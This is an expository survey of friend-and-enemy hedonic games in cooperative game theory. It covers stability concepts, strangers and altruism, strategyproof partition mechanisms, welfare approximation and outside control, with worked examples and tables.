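Barrot and colleagues also state that the core is never empty if extraverted agents have mutual relations. They derive this from Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez's condition that every set of agents contains a team that is best for all its members. The three-person chain does not meet this condition, since A most wants to be alone with B, while B wants both A and C. The result can still be proved by combining the two earlier algorithms. This proof treats each component of friends as a block and lets blocks share a team only if members of different blocks are all unknown to one another. All agents then have all their friends and no avoidable enemies, so everyone prefers a larger team, and one can form the largest team first.

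The following table summarises the results for friends-first preferences when relations may be one-sided.

| Attitude to agents who are neither friends nor enemies | Core | Strict core | Individually stable partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are none | never empty | never empty | always exists |
| Slight dislike | never empty | never empty | always exists |
| Indifference | never empty | can be empty | may not exist |
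| Slight liking | can be empty | can be empty | may not exist |

### Single moves that nobody objects to

Barrot and colleagues show with a game of twelve agents that an individually stable partition may not exist when agents can be neutral. Agents 1, 2 and 3 move around, while the other nine form three trios, X, Y and Z, that always stay together. Agents 1 and 2 can join X, agents 2 and 3 can join Y, and agents 3 and 1 can join Z. Each trio is neutral towards the two agents that can join it and dislikes the third.

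Each visitor has two friends in either of its two trios, but one trio also contains an enemy: X for agent 1, Y for agent 2 and Z for agent 3. Agent 1 also likes 2, 2 likes 3, and 3 likes 1, but each is neutral toward the agent that likes it. A visitor therefore prefers the trio without an enemy, unless the visitor it likes is in the other one.

| Who moves | Why | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 and 2 in X, 3 in Y |
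| 2 goes to Y | to be with 3 | 1 in X, 2 and 3 in Y |
| 1 goes to Z | to avoid an enemy | 2 and 3 in Y, 1 in Z |
| 3 goes to Z | to be with 1 | 2 in Y, 1 and 3 in Z |
| 2 goes to X | to avoid an enemy | 2 in X, 1 and 3 in Z |
| 1 goes to X | to be with 2 | 1 and 2 in X, 3 in Z |
| 3 goes to Y | to avoid an enemy | 1 and 2 in X, 3 in Y |

The moves can go on forever because the agents who accept a newcomer are neutral towards it and gain nothing.

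Barrot and colleagues left open how hard it is to decide whether an individually stable partition exists with neutrals. Chen and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, again by reduction from exact cover by 3-sets. They create one agent for each element, each of whom likes the next, and trios like those above. The element agents stop moving only if they are all in one team and each also has a friend in it who represents a triple containing its element. If two triples overlap, one of their agents dislikes the other and would leave. The triples in the team must therefore contain every element exactly once.

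The problem is easy if the arrows of friendship form no loops. One can then order the agents so that each comes after all its friends. Each agent in turn joins the best team that contains a friend and accepts it, or starts a new team if there is none. No agent has a friend who arrives later, and newcomers cannot join a team where anyone dislikes them, so nobody has a reason to reconsider. Chen and colleagues show that a similar method gives a Nash-stable partition if the arrows of friendship and enmity together form no loops. The two-agent chase does not meet this condition, because the arrows from A to B and from B to A form a loop.

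For friends-first preferences with mutual friendships, Chen and colleagues give an even simpler construction, which leaves each agent without friends alone and puts all others in one team. This partition is Nash stable because agents in the large team have all their friends there and would lose them by leaving, while agents without friends cannot gain by joining anyone.

This construction can put people in very unattractive teams. Suppose there are 50 pairs of friends, and all other relations among these 100 people are hostile. The single team gives each person a utility of only 2, as in the circle of 100 people. The partition into pairs is also Nash stable and gives each person 100.

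### Strangers who turn out to be friends or enemies

People often have to form teams before they know each other. *Friend- and Enemy-oriented Hedonic Games with Strangers* (Schlueter and Yokoo, 2024) models this situation by assuming that every stranger later turns out to be either a friend or an enemy. A partition is possibly stable if it is stable in at least one of the possible outcomes, and necessarily stable if it is stable in all of them. The idea comes from the study of elections with some unknown votes, where a possible winner can still win and a necessary winner wins whatever the unknown votes are.

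If all agents are strangers to each other, every partition is possibly stable, since all teammates might turn out to be friends and all others enemies. No partition is necessarily stable, even with only two agents. If the two are apart, they may turn out to be friends and want to be together. If they are together, they may turn out to be enemies and both want to leave. Nobody would object in either case, so even contractual individual stability fails.

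With 30 unknown relations, there are about a billion possible outcomes. But testing whether a partition is necessarily Nash stable requires checking only the worst case, where all strangers in the same team become enemies and all strangers in different teams become friends. If no agent wants to move in that case, none will in any other. Testing for possible Nash stability requires checking only the opposite case. Both tests take polynomial time, as do those for individual and contractual individual stability. Testing whether a partition is necessarily core stable is coNP-complete under both priority rules, as is testing for core stability without strangers.

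Suppose B is friends with both A and C, who are strangers to each other. Under enemies-first preferences, no partition is necessarily individually stable.

- If A and B are together and C is alone, A and C may turn out to be friends. C would then want to join, and both would welcome it. The same applies if B and C are together and A is alone.
- If all three are together, A and C may turn out to be enemies, and both would want to leave.
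- If A and C are together without B, they may turn out to be friends and would welcome B.
- If all three are alone, A and B want to form a team in any case.

Under friends-first preferences, the team of all three is necessarily strictly core stable and Nash stable, because A and C would rather stay with B even if they turned out to be each other's enemies. But Schlueter and Yokoo give a friends-first game with no necessarily core-stable partition, even though all relations are mutual and each agent has at most one stranger and more known friends than strangers. They also give an enemies-first game with no such partition, even though it meets the same conditions and has only one pair of strangers.

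Under both rules, if every agent is a known friend of somebody, a single team of all agents is necessarily contractually individually stable. An agent may want to leave, but a teammate who likes it will refuse to let it go.

When relations are mutual, deciding whether a necessarily contractually individually stable partition exists takes polynomial time under both rules. Deciding whether a necessarily Nash-stable partition exists also takes polynomial time under friends-first preferences. When relations may be one-sided, deciding whether a necessarily individually stable partition exists is NP-complete under both rules, although one always exists if there are no strangers.

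Schlueter and Yokoo also consider internal stability, which only requires that no group within a single team would gain by leaving together. A necessarily internally stable partition always exists, but this guarantee is weak because putting each agent in a team of their own is enough to meet it. Necessary stability is otherwise very demanding, because the model has no probabilities and a partition therefore fails even if only one very unlikely outcome would upset it.

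### Ranking friends and enemies

Lang, Rey, Rothe and two colleagues had already applied possible and necessary stability to a different kind of uncertainty in 2015. In their model, each agent divides the others into friends, neutrals and enemies, and ranks its friends and its enemies. Kerkmann, Lang and colleagues extended the work in 2020.

Such rankings show how agents compare some teams but not others. Team S is at least as good as team T if each friend in T can be matched with a different friend in S who is at least as good, and each enemy in S with a different enemy in T who is at least as bad. For example, if an agent likes friend B more than friend C, and C more than friend D, it prefers a team with B and D to a team with only C. But we cannot tell from the ranking whether it prefers B alone to C and D together, or whether one friend makes up for one enemy.

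A partition is possibly stable if it is stable under some complete preferences that fit the rankings, and necessarily stable if it is stable under all such preferences. Agents in this model already know who their friends and enemies are. The uncertainty is about how they compare different combinations of them, whereas in Schlueter and Yokoo's model it is about who will turn out to be a friend.

### Caring about friends' happiness

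Agents may also care how happy their friends are. *Altruistic Hedonic Games* (Kerkmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), whose model first appeared in 2016, gives an example with four players. Player 2 is friends with players 1 and 3, and player 4 has no friends. A friends-first player 1 is indifferent between the teams {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}, since each gives it one friend and one enemy. But player 2 is happier in the first team, where it has two friends, so player 1 might prefer that team for player 2's sake.

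Let v_i(C) be the usual friends-first utility of player i in team C, with mutual friendships and no neutrals:

v_i(C) = n × (i's friends in C) − (i's enemies in C).

Let A_i(C) be the average of v_j(C) over all of i's friends j in C, or 0 if i has no friends there. Let B_i(C) be the same average with i itself included. The three degrees of altruism are then

- selfish-first: u_i(C) = w × v_i(C) + A_i(C)
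- equal-treatment: u_i(C) = B_i(C)
- altruistic-treatment: u_i(C) = v_i(C) + w × A_i(C)

The weight w is at least n⁴, large enough that one consideration always takes priority over the other. Selfish-first players consider themselves first and their friends only to break ties, while altruistic-treatment players do the reverse. In a second version of each model, the minimum replaces the average, so players care about whoever is least happy.

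*Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (Rothe and Schlotter, 2025) gives an example with five players. Players a, b and c are mutual friends, as are b, c and d. Player e's only friend is d, and a and d are enemies. Suppose all five are in one team, and a, b, c and d consider forming a team without e.

| Player | v_i with all five together | v_i if the other four leave e |
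|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 9 |
| b and c | 14 | 15 |
| d | 14 | 9 |
| e | 2 | 0 |

Players a, b and c would each lose an enemy, but d would lose a friend. Player d would therefore refuse if it cared only about itself, but would agree if it were altruistic.

| Model | d's utility with all five | d's utility without e |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish-first, average | 14w + 10 | 9w + 15 |
| Equal-treatment, average | 11 | 13 |
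| Altruistic-treatment, average | 10w + 14 | 15w + 9 |
| Selfish-first, minimum | 14w + 2 | 9w + 15 |
| Equal-treatment, minimum | 2 | 9 |
| Altruistic-treatment, minimum | 2w + 14 | 15w + 9 |

Under equal and altruistic treatment, d wants to leave. In the versions that use averages, b and c still refuse, because they care about d, whose v_i falls from 14 to 9. In the versions that use the minimum, b and c agree, because their least happy friend is a, whose v_i rises from 8 to 9, so the four players block the team of five.

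This altruism is strange because d raises its utility by abandoning e, its unhappiest friend, who becomes even unhappier but no longer counts. In *Altruism in Coalition Formation Games* (2020), Kerkmann and Rothe argued that leaving out friends in other teams is a major disadvantage of the model. They proposed that players care about all their friends, whichever team they are in. In the example, e's 0 would then still count after the split. Player d's average under equal treatment would fall from 11 to 9.75 and its minimum from 2 to 0, so d would stay. The resulting games are no longer hedonic, because a player's utility also depends on teams it does not belong to.

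Kerkmann and colleagues show that even in the original model of altruism, a Nash-stable partition always exists, meaning one in which no single player gains by moving. One such partition is again the one that puts each player without friends in a team of their own and everyone else in one large team. Everyone in the large team has at least one friend and therefore a positive v_i, as do all their friends, while anyone who moved out would have a utility of at most 0.

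Stability against groups is harder to check. Kerkmann and colleagues proved that checking core stability is coNP-complete for both selfish-first versions. In November 2025, Rothe and Schlotter showed that the same holds in the other four cases, which are equal and altruistic treatment with players considering either the average or the minimum. All four proofs start from the problem of finding k people in a network who are all linked to one another.

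1. Each person and each link in the network has a representative, who is in a team with players that would never join a blocking team.
2. Representatives care about their friends, so they only join a blocking team where those friends have enough friends too. As a result, every person represented in it must have at least k − 1 links that are also represented.
3. A group in which everyone has at least k − 1 links contains at least k people and k(k − 1)/2 links.
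4. Some representatives would have no more friends than before and join only if they have fewer enemies. This limits the size of the blocking team, which has just enough room for k people and k(k − 1)/2 links. The k people must therefore all be linked.

Hoffjan, Kerkmann and Rothe (2024) had already proved the same for games in which friends in other teams count, so checking core stability is coNP-complete in every version. Rothe and Schlotter leave open how hard it is to decide whether one of these games has a core-stable or strictly core-stable partition.

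## Choosing a partition from reported friendships: welfare, honesty and outside influence

The organiser of a summer camp or workshop often asks people whom they would like to be with and then assigns the teams. The organiser knows only what people report, and they may lie if that gets them a better team. Game theorists use the term "mechanism" for a rule that turns these reports into a partition. A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can get a better team by lying, whatever the others report. It is group strategyproof if no set of agents can lie together so that at least one gains and none loses.

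### Why lying to the components algorithm does not pay

Under friends-first preferences, the organiser can draw an arrow from each person to everyone they name as a friend and make each strongly connected component a team. A person who lies can only add or remove their own outgoing arrows, and this does not get them a team they prefer.

1. Whether another agent can reach i by following arrows does not depend on i's own arrows, since a path to i ends when it gets there. Only agents who can reach i can ever be its teammates.
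2. If i is honest, its team contains all of its friends who can reach it, because the arrow from i to such a friend completes a loop. No lie can bring i another friend.
3. If i lies but keeps all these friends, it also keeps everyone else in its honest team. A path leads from i to each of them through one of these friends, and i cannot change the rest of the path.
4. A lie can therefore only cost i a friend, add enemies or change nothing.

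In the three-person chain, A wants to be with B but not C. If A stops naming B as a friend, it ends up alone, and if it keeps naming B, it is grouped with C too, because B and C are friends.

Klaus and colleagues prove that groups cannot gain by lying either. Their proof starts with the last component, whose members have all their friends inside it. If some agents' lies split this component, one of the resulting pieces has no reported arrow to the others but does have a true one. The agent at the start of that true arrow must have lied, and has lost a friend. The component therefore stays together, and the same argument applies to the one before it, and so on.

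### No other core-stable mechanism is honest

Several partitions are often core stable, so an organiser might want to choose one with smaller teams. Klaus and colleagues prove that any rule for doing so gives some agent a reason to lie in at least one game. The components algorithm is the only mechanism that is both core stable and strategyproof.

In the earlier example, Q and R are mutual friends, R also likes P, and P likes only Q. The single team {P,Q,R} and the split into {P} and {Q,R} are both strictly core stable. If the organiser chooses the split, R can claim to like only P. The reported friendships then form a single circle, so the only core-stable partition is the single team, which gives R both friends instead of one.

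The general proof extends this idea. Suppose a core-stable, strategyproof mechanism splits some component, and a member drops one friend from its report without breaking the component up. The mechanism must still split the component, or somebody would have a reason to lie. Klaus and colleagues repeat this step until nobody can drop another friend without breaking the component up, then show that the mechanism must keep it whole.

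The result also holds for the wider set of friends-first preferences that Klaus and colleagues study, as long as each agent could have any set of others as its friends. This wider set includes, for example, the preferences of agents who rank their friends and care most about the best one. Alcalde and Revilla had proved a similar result for top-responsive preferences, where their top covering algorithm is the only mechanism that is both core-stable and strategyproof.

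Giving up core stability allows other mechanisms that give agents no reason to lie. Klaus and colleagues describe one that first puts each agent with no friends in a team of its own. It then does the same with anyone whose friends are all in teams of their own, and repeats this until every remaining agent has a remaining friend. Finally, it puts each remaining agent with all of its remaining friends. The mechanism is group strategyproof and its partitions are Pareto optimal. But if P likes only Q, and Q and R like only each other, it puts all three together, even though Q and R would rather be without P.

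If agents can be neutral, no mechanism is both core stable and group strategyproof. In the earlier example, the rivals P and Q both like the neutral agent M. Whichever core-stable partition the organiser chooses, at least one rival is not alone with M. M can make that rival better off, at no loss to itself, by claiming to like only that rival and dislike the other. Under the components algorithm, however, no group can lie in a way that makes every member better off.

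Klaus and colleagues also consider the reverse priority, where an agent is worse off when an enemy joins, even if friends join too. If agents may prefer some friends to others, the core can be empty, as in the ring of five, so no mechanism can always choose a core-stable partition, whether or not it is strategyproof. Under the usual enemies-first rule, which only counts friends and enemies, core stability and strategyproofness are compatible, but the organiser would have to find largest cliques, which is NP-hard.

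### Three measures of welfare

An organiser may care more about how well off people are than about whether they would leave their teams. There are three common ways to measure welfare.

- Total welfare, also called utilitarian welfare, is the sum of all agents' utilities.
- Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off agent.
- Nash welfare is based on the product of all agents' utilities. It has nothing to do with Nash stability except the name of John Nash, who used such a product in his theory of bargaining.

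The three-person chain gives the following values. The partition {A}, {B,C} has the same welfare as {A,B}, {C}.

| Rule | Partition | Utilities of A, B, C | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends first | {A,B,C} | 2, 6, 2 | 10 | 2 | 24 |
| Friends first | {A,B}, {C} | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weight | {A,B,C} | 0, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weight | {A,B}, {C} | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
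| Enemies first | {A,B,C} | −2, 2, −2 | −2 | −2 | not defined |
| Enemies first | {A,B}, {C} | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Under friends-first preferences, the team of three scores highest on all three measures and is also the only strictly core-stable partition. Under enemies-first preferences, the minimum and the product are 0 for the partition {A,B}, {C} and also when everybody is alone, so only the sum reflects the improvement from forming a pair.

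The product in the fifth row would be 8, the highest for that rule, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Pagano and Schlenga, 2026) avoids this by allowing only partitions in which nobody would rather be alone. It also takes the nth root of the product, which gives 2.9 for the first row. Without the root, halving the utility of each of 100 agents would divide welfare by 2¹⁰⁰ instead of by 2.

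Nash welfare, the product of the agents' utilities, has an advantage over their sum when agents can report values of any size. An agent who multiplies all its values by ten gets more weight in the sum, but the product becomes ten times larger for every partition, so the ranking by Nash welfare stays the same.

### When the best partition is not stable

In the circle of 100 friends-first agents, each agent likes only the next. The only core-stable partition puts everybody in one team, which gives a total utility of 200. The organiser can raise the total to 8,190, the highest possible, by cutting the circle into ten teams of ten neighbours. The first nine agents in each team then have one friend and eight enemies, for a utility of 92 each. The last agent in each team has nine enemies and no friend, for a utility of −9, so ten agents would rather be alone.

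The stable partition is best here by both the minimum and the product of utilities, because in any other partition somebody has no friend in their team and so has a utility of at most 0.

The opposite can happen under enemies-first preferences. If A, B and C are mutual friends and D's only friend is C, the core-stable partition {A,B,C}, {D} has a total utility of 6, but D's utility is 0. In {A,B}, {C,D}, everyone has a utility of 1, so the minimum and the product are higher, although the total is only 4. But this partition is not core stable, because A, B and C would each gain by leaving to form a team of three.

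The components algorithm, which gives agents no reason to lie about their friendships, can also miss a stable partition with higher total welfare. When it merges the two friends-first departments of 50 because of the one friendship between them, total welfare falls from 490,000 to 485,202, although keeping them apart is also strictly core stable.

### What honesty costs

A mechanism's approximation ratio measures how far it can fall short of the best partition. It is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare the mechanism achieves, in the game where this quotient is largest. A mechanism with a ratio of 1 always finds a best partition, and one with a ratio of 4 always achieves at least a quarter of the highest possible welfare.

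The components algorithm has no finite ratio for total welfare. Suppose that in a group of three, B likes A and there are no other friendships. The algorithm puts each agent in a team alone, for a total of 0. Putting A and B together gives B a utility of 3 and A a utility of −1, for a total of 2. No other partition has a positive total, so any mechanism with a finite ratio must put A with B, although A would rather be alone. When friendships can be one-sided, no mechanism with a finite ratio can therefore guarantee individual rationality, or the core stability that requires it.

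Choosing the partition with the highest total utility also rewards lying. Suppose B, C and D are mutual friends, A likes only B, and none of them likes A. Under friends-first preferences with four agents, a friend is worth 4 and an enemy −1. Without A, the other three have a total utility of 24. Adding A would give A a utility of 4 − 2 = 2 but reduce each of the others' utility by 1, for a total of 23, so the organiser leaves A out. If A claims to like C as well, the total with A included appears to be 28, and the organiser adds A to the group.

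In *Strategyproof mechanisms for friends and enemies games*, Flammini, Kodric and Varricchio (2020) looked for mechanisms that guarantee some total welfare and give agents nothing to gain by misreporting their friendships. For friends-first games, their deterministic mechanism has a ratio of n, the number of agents, so with 100 agents it might achieve only a hundredth of the best total welfare. A second mechanism makes some choices at random and has an expected ratio of 4.

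For enemies-first games, their mechanism has a ratio of (1 + √2)n, or about 2.4n. They prove that even without the requirement of honesty, getting within a factor of n¹⁻ᵉ is NP-hard for any fixed e above 0, so no polynomial-time algorithm is likely to do much better. The 2022 journal version adds a strategyproof mechanism that achieves a ratio of 1 + √2 but takes exponential time. The main obstacle to a good ratio in these games is therefore computational, since requiring honesty alone worsens the ratio by at most a constant factor.

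### Lies that require knowing what others report

A's lie about C works only because of what the others happen to report. If A does not know their reports, the lie could put it in a team with C and without B. Flammini, Fomenko and Varricchio (2025), in *Non-obvious Manipulability in Hedonic Games with Friends Appreciation Preferences*, therefore use a weaker requirement than strategyproofness. A mechanism is non-obviously manipulable if, across all the reports the others could make, no lie gives an agent a better best case or a better worst case than the truth.

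A's lie is non-obvious by this test. A's best outcome is to be alone with B, which A can already get by reporting honestly if B likes only A and the others like nobody. A's worst outcome is to be with C and D but not B. This happens if C and D like A and each other while B likes nobody, and no report by A can prevent it.

Flammini and colleagues use a more general version of this situation, which they call an octopus graph. A "head" of at least half the agents are all friends with each other and like agent i. There are no other friendships, except that i may like some of the other agents. The partition with the highest total welfare then puts i with the head and each remaining agent on its own, whatever i reports, so i cannot avoid this by lying even if it dislikes everyone in the head. With further constructions of this kind, they prove that some mechanism for friends-first games always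 maximises total welfare and is non-obviously manipulable.

Maximising total welfare is NP-hard, however, so they also give a deterministic, non-obviously manipulable mechanism that runs in polynomial time and has a ratio of 4 + o(1), where o(1) shrinks towards 0 as the number of agents grows. The earlier deterministic mechanism rules out every profitable lie but has a ratio of n, so an organiser who can tolerate lies that require detailed knowledge of other people's reports gets a much better guarantee from the new mechanism.

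Under enemies-first preferences, every mechanism that maximises total welfare is obviously manipulable. Suppose A, B, C and D all like each other, except that A dislikes D. If a friend is worth 1 and an enemy −4, one team of all four has a total welfare of 3 + 3 + 3 − 2 = 7, while a team of three with one person left out has only 6. The mechanism therefore puts A with D, which gives A a utility of −2. If A instead claims to dislike everyone, each teammate could gain at most 1 from A while A would appear to lose 4, so the mechanism always leaves A alone. Even without knowing anything about the others, A can see that this lie guarantees a utility of 0, whereas honesty can lead to −2 or worse.

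### How close algorithms can get to the best partition

Even if everyone is honest, finding the best partition is usually hard. In *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025) show that getting within a factor of n¹⁻ᵉ of the maximum total welfare is NP-hard, even if all relations are mutual and every value is 1, 0 or −1. The difficulty therefore does not come from the very large negative values in enemies-first games.

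The proof starts from the problem of finding a largest clique in a network. Each person in the network becomes an agent, with linked people neutral towards each other and unlinked people enemies. One extra agent, the host, is friends with everybody. If the host's team contains two people who are enemies, sending one of them away removes one friendship and at least one enmity, so the total does not fall. The best partition therefore puts the host with a largest clique, and its total is proportional to the clique's size. An algorithm that came close to the best total would also find a clique close to the largest, and finding such a clique is known to be NP-hard.

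The same holds if every value is 1 or −1 and relations may be one-sided. Each neutral pair can be replaced by a pair in which one agent likes the other but is disliked in return, which also adds 0 to the total. If all relations are mutual and nobody is neutral, maximising the total is still NP-hard, but Bullinger and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant ratio.

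A better guarantee is possible when all values in the game, including those between agents in different teams, sum to at least 0. With equal weights, this means that there are at least as many friendly opinions as hostile ones. A randomised algorithm then has an approximation ratio that grows only with the logarithm of n. It builds on an algorithm for correlation clustering, which scores a partition by half the sum of values inside teams minus half the sum between teams. Total welfare equals this score plus half the sum of all values, which is the same for every partition. Adding this non-negative constant to both the best score and the algorithm's score cannot make the ratio worse.

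Typical enemies-first games may also be easier than the worst ones. If friendships are random, Bullinger and colleagues can, with high probability, find a partition within a constant factor of the best total. In another of their models, each agent has a role, such as engineer or designer, and a team should not contain two agents with the same role. Any two agents with different roles are incompatible with probability p. The factor is again constant when p is small, and logarithmic when p is larger.

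*Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (Elkind, Flammini and Varricchio, 2026) studies how to make the worst-off agent as well off as possible under both priority rules. If any agent has no friends, the best possible minimum is 0, and leaving everyone alone achieves it. Otherwise, a simple approach under friends-first preferences is to put everyone in one team. An agent with two friends then gets 2n − (n − 3) = n + 3, compared with at most 2n in any partition, so if everyone has at least two friends, the best possible minimum is less than twice the minimum with one team. But an agent with only one friend gets n − (n − 2) = 2, compared with at most n, so the best possible minimum can be as much as n/2 times the minimum with one team.

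Elkind and colleagues give algorithms that keep the ratio below 2 even when some agents have only one friend, if all friendships are mutual or the algorithm can make random choices. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard.

Under enemies-first preferences, every agent can have positive utility only if they can divide into cliques of at least two mutual friends. Any clique of four or more can be split into pairs and trios, and a known polynomial-time algorithm finds a division into pairs and trios if one exists. Everyone then has a utility of at least 1, and nobody could have more than n − 1, so the ratio is at most n − 1. Elkind and colleagues prove that achieving a much lower ratio is NP-hard, even when all friendships are mutual.

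Pagano and Schlenga's algorithms for Nash welfare have similar ratios. In the table, each ratio is for a polynomial-time algorithm.

| Measure | Friends first | Enemies first |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4 + o(1) | (1 + √2)n |
| Worst-off agent | below 2 if everyone has at least two friends or friendships are mutual, otherwise n/2 | n − 1 |
| Nash welfare | 2n | n − 1 |

Pagano and Schlenga prove that maximising Nash welfare is NP-hard under enemies-first preferences, even when friendships are mutual. For additively separable games in general, even getting within a factor of 1.0000759 of the optimum is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm finds the optimum if teams can have at most two members or if there can be at most two teams, but the problem is hard with a limit of three or more.

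When values are symmetric and agents need every teammate's consent to leave, no agent can move from a partition with positive Nash welfare. Each agent has positive utility, so at least one teammate benefits from its presence and will refuse to let it go. This is true even if the partition is far from the best.

### Adding and removing people

An outsider may be able to influence which teams form without lying or assigning anyone to a team. Chen, Guttmann and colleagues study an outsider who can add up to k agents from a given list, or remove up to k existing ones (*Control in Hedonic Games*, 2026). They consider three goals for the outsider, each requiring a stable partition with a particular feature.

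- A given agent is not alone. A manager might hire someone who would connect an isolated new employee to a team.
- Two given agents are in the same team. A department chair who wants two researchers to work together might reassign a colleague who gets in the way.
- Everyone is in one team. A funding agency might pay for postdocs who would join several small laboratories only if all of them merge.

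For friends-first agents, the results are as follows when the partition must be individually rational, individually stable or core stable.

| Goal | Adding agents | Removing agents |
|---|---|---|
| A given agent is not alone | polynomial time | never helps |
| Two given agents are together | polynomial time | never helps |
| Everyone is together | polynomial time for each fixed k, but W[2]-hard | polynomial time |

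W[2]-hardness is strong evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable, so the time needed probably grows steeply with k.

An agent can have teammates in a core-stable partition only if it is part of a loop of friendships, which means its strongly connected component has more than one member. Suppose P likes Q, and Q and R like only each other. P is alone in every core-stable partition because nobody likes P. If the outsider adds S, whom Q likes and who likes P, then P, Q and S form a loop. R and Q like each other, so all four agents are now in one component, and putting them all in one team is strictly core stable. To connect an agent to others or a pair to each other, the outsider looks for the smallest set of newcomers who complete the necessary loops.

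Removing agents can break loops but never creates one, so the department chair's plan cannot work if the researchers put friends first. If the two could not be together in a core-stable partition before the colleague was removed, they still can't be afterward. But removing people can bring everyone who remains into one team. To do this under core stability, the outsider keeps the largest component and removes everyone else, which works if it takes no more than k removals.

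Bringing everyone together by adding agents is harder because the newcomers have to connect everybody at once. Even for individual rationality, each existing agent without friends needs one among the newcomers, and finding the fewest newcomers that give every such agent a friend is a set cover problem. If friendships contain no loops even when all possible newcomers are included, none of the three goals can be achieved.

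When friendships can be one-sided, achieving either of the first two goals under Nash stability is NP-complete, whether the outsider adds or removes agents. This is true even when k is 0, where the problem is just to decide whether the goal can be met without any change. If friendships are mutual, the results for Nash stability are the same as in the table.

With arbitrary additive values, deciding whether adding agents can bring two given agents together is NP-complete, even if the partition only has to be individually rational. Removing agents still cannot help under individual rationality, because the outsider could instead leave them in the game, each in a team of their own, without making anybody else worse off. For core stability, the first two goals are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, again even when k is 0. Bringing everyone together is easier because there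 is only one partition to check, but it is still coNP-complete.
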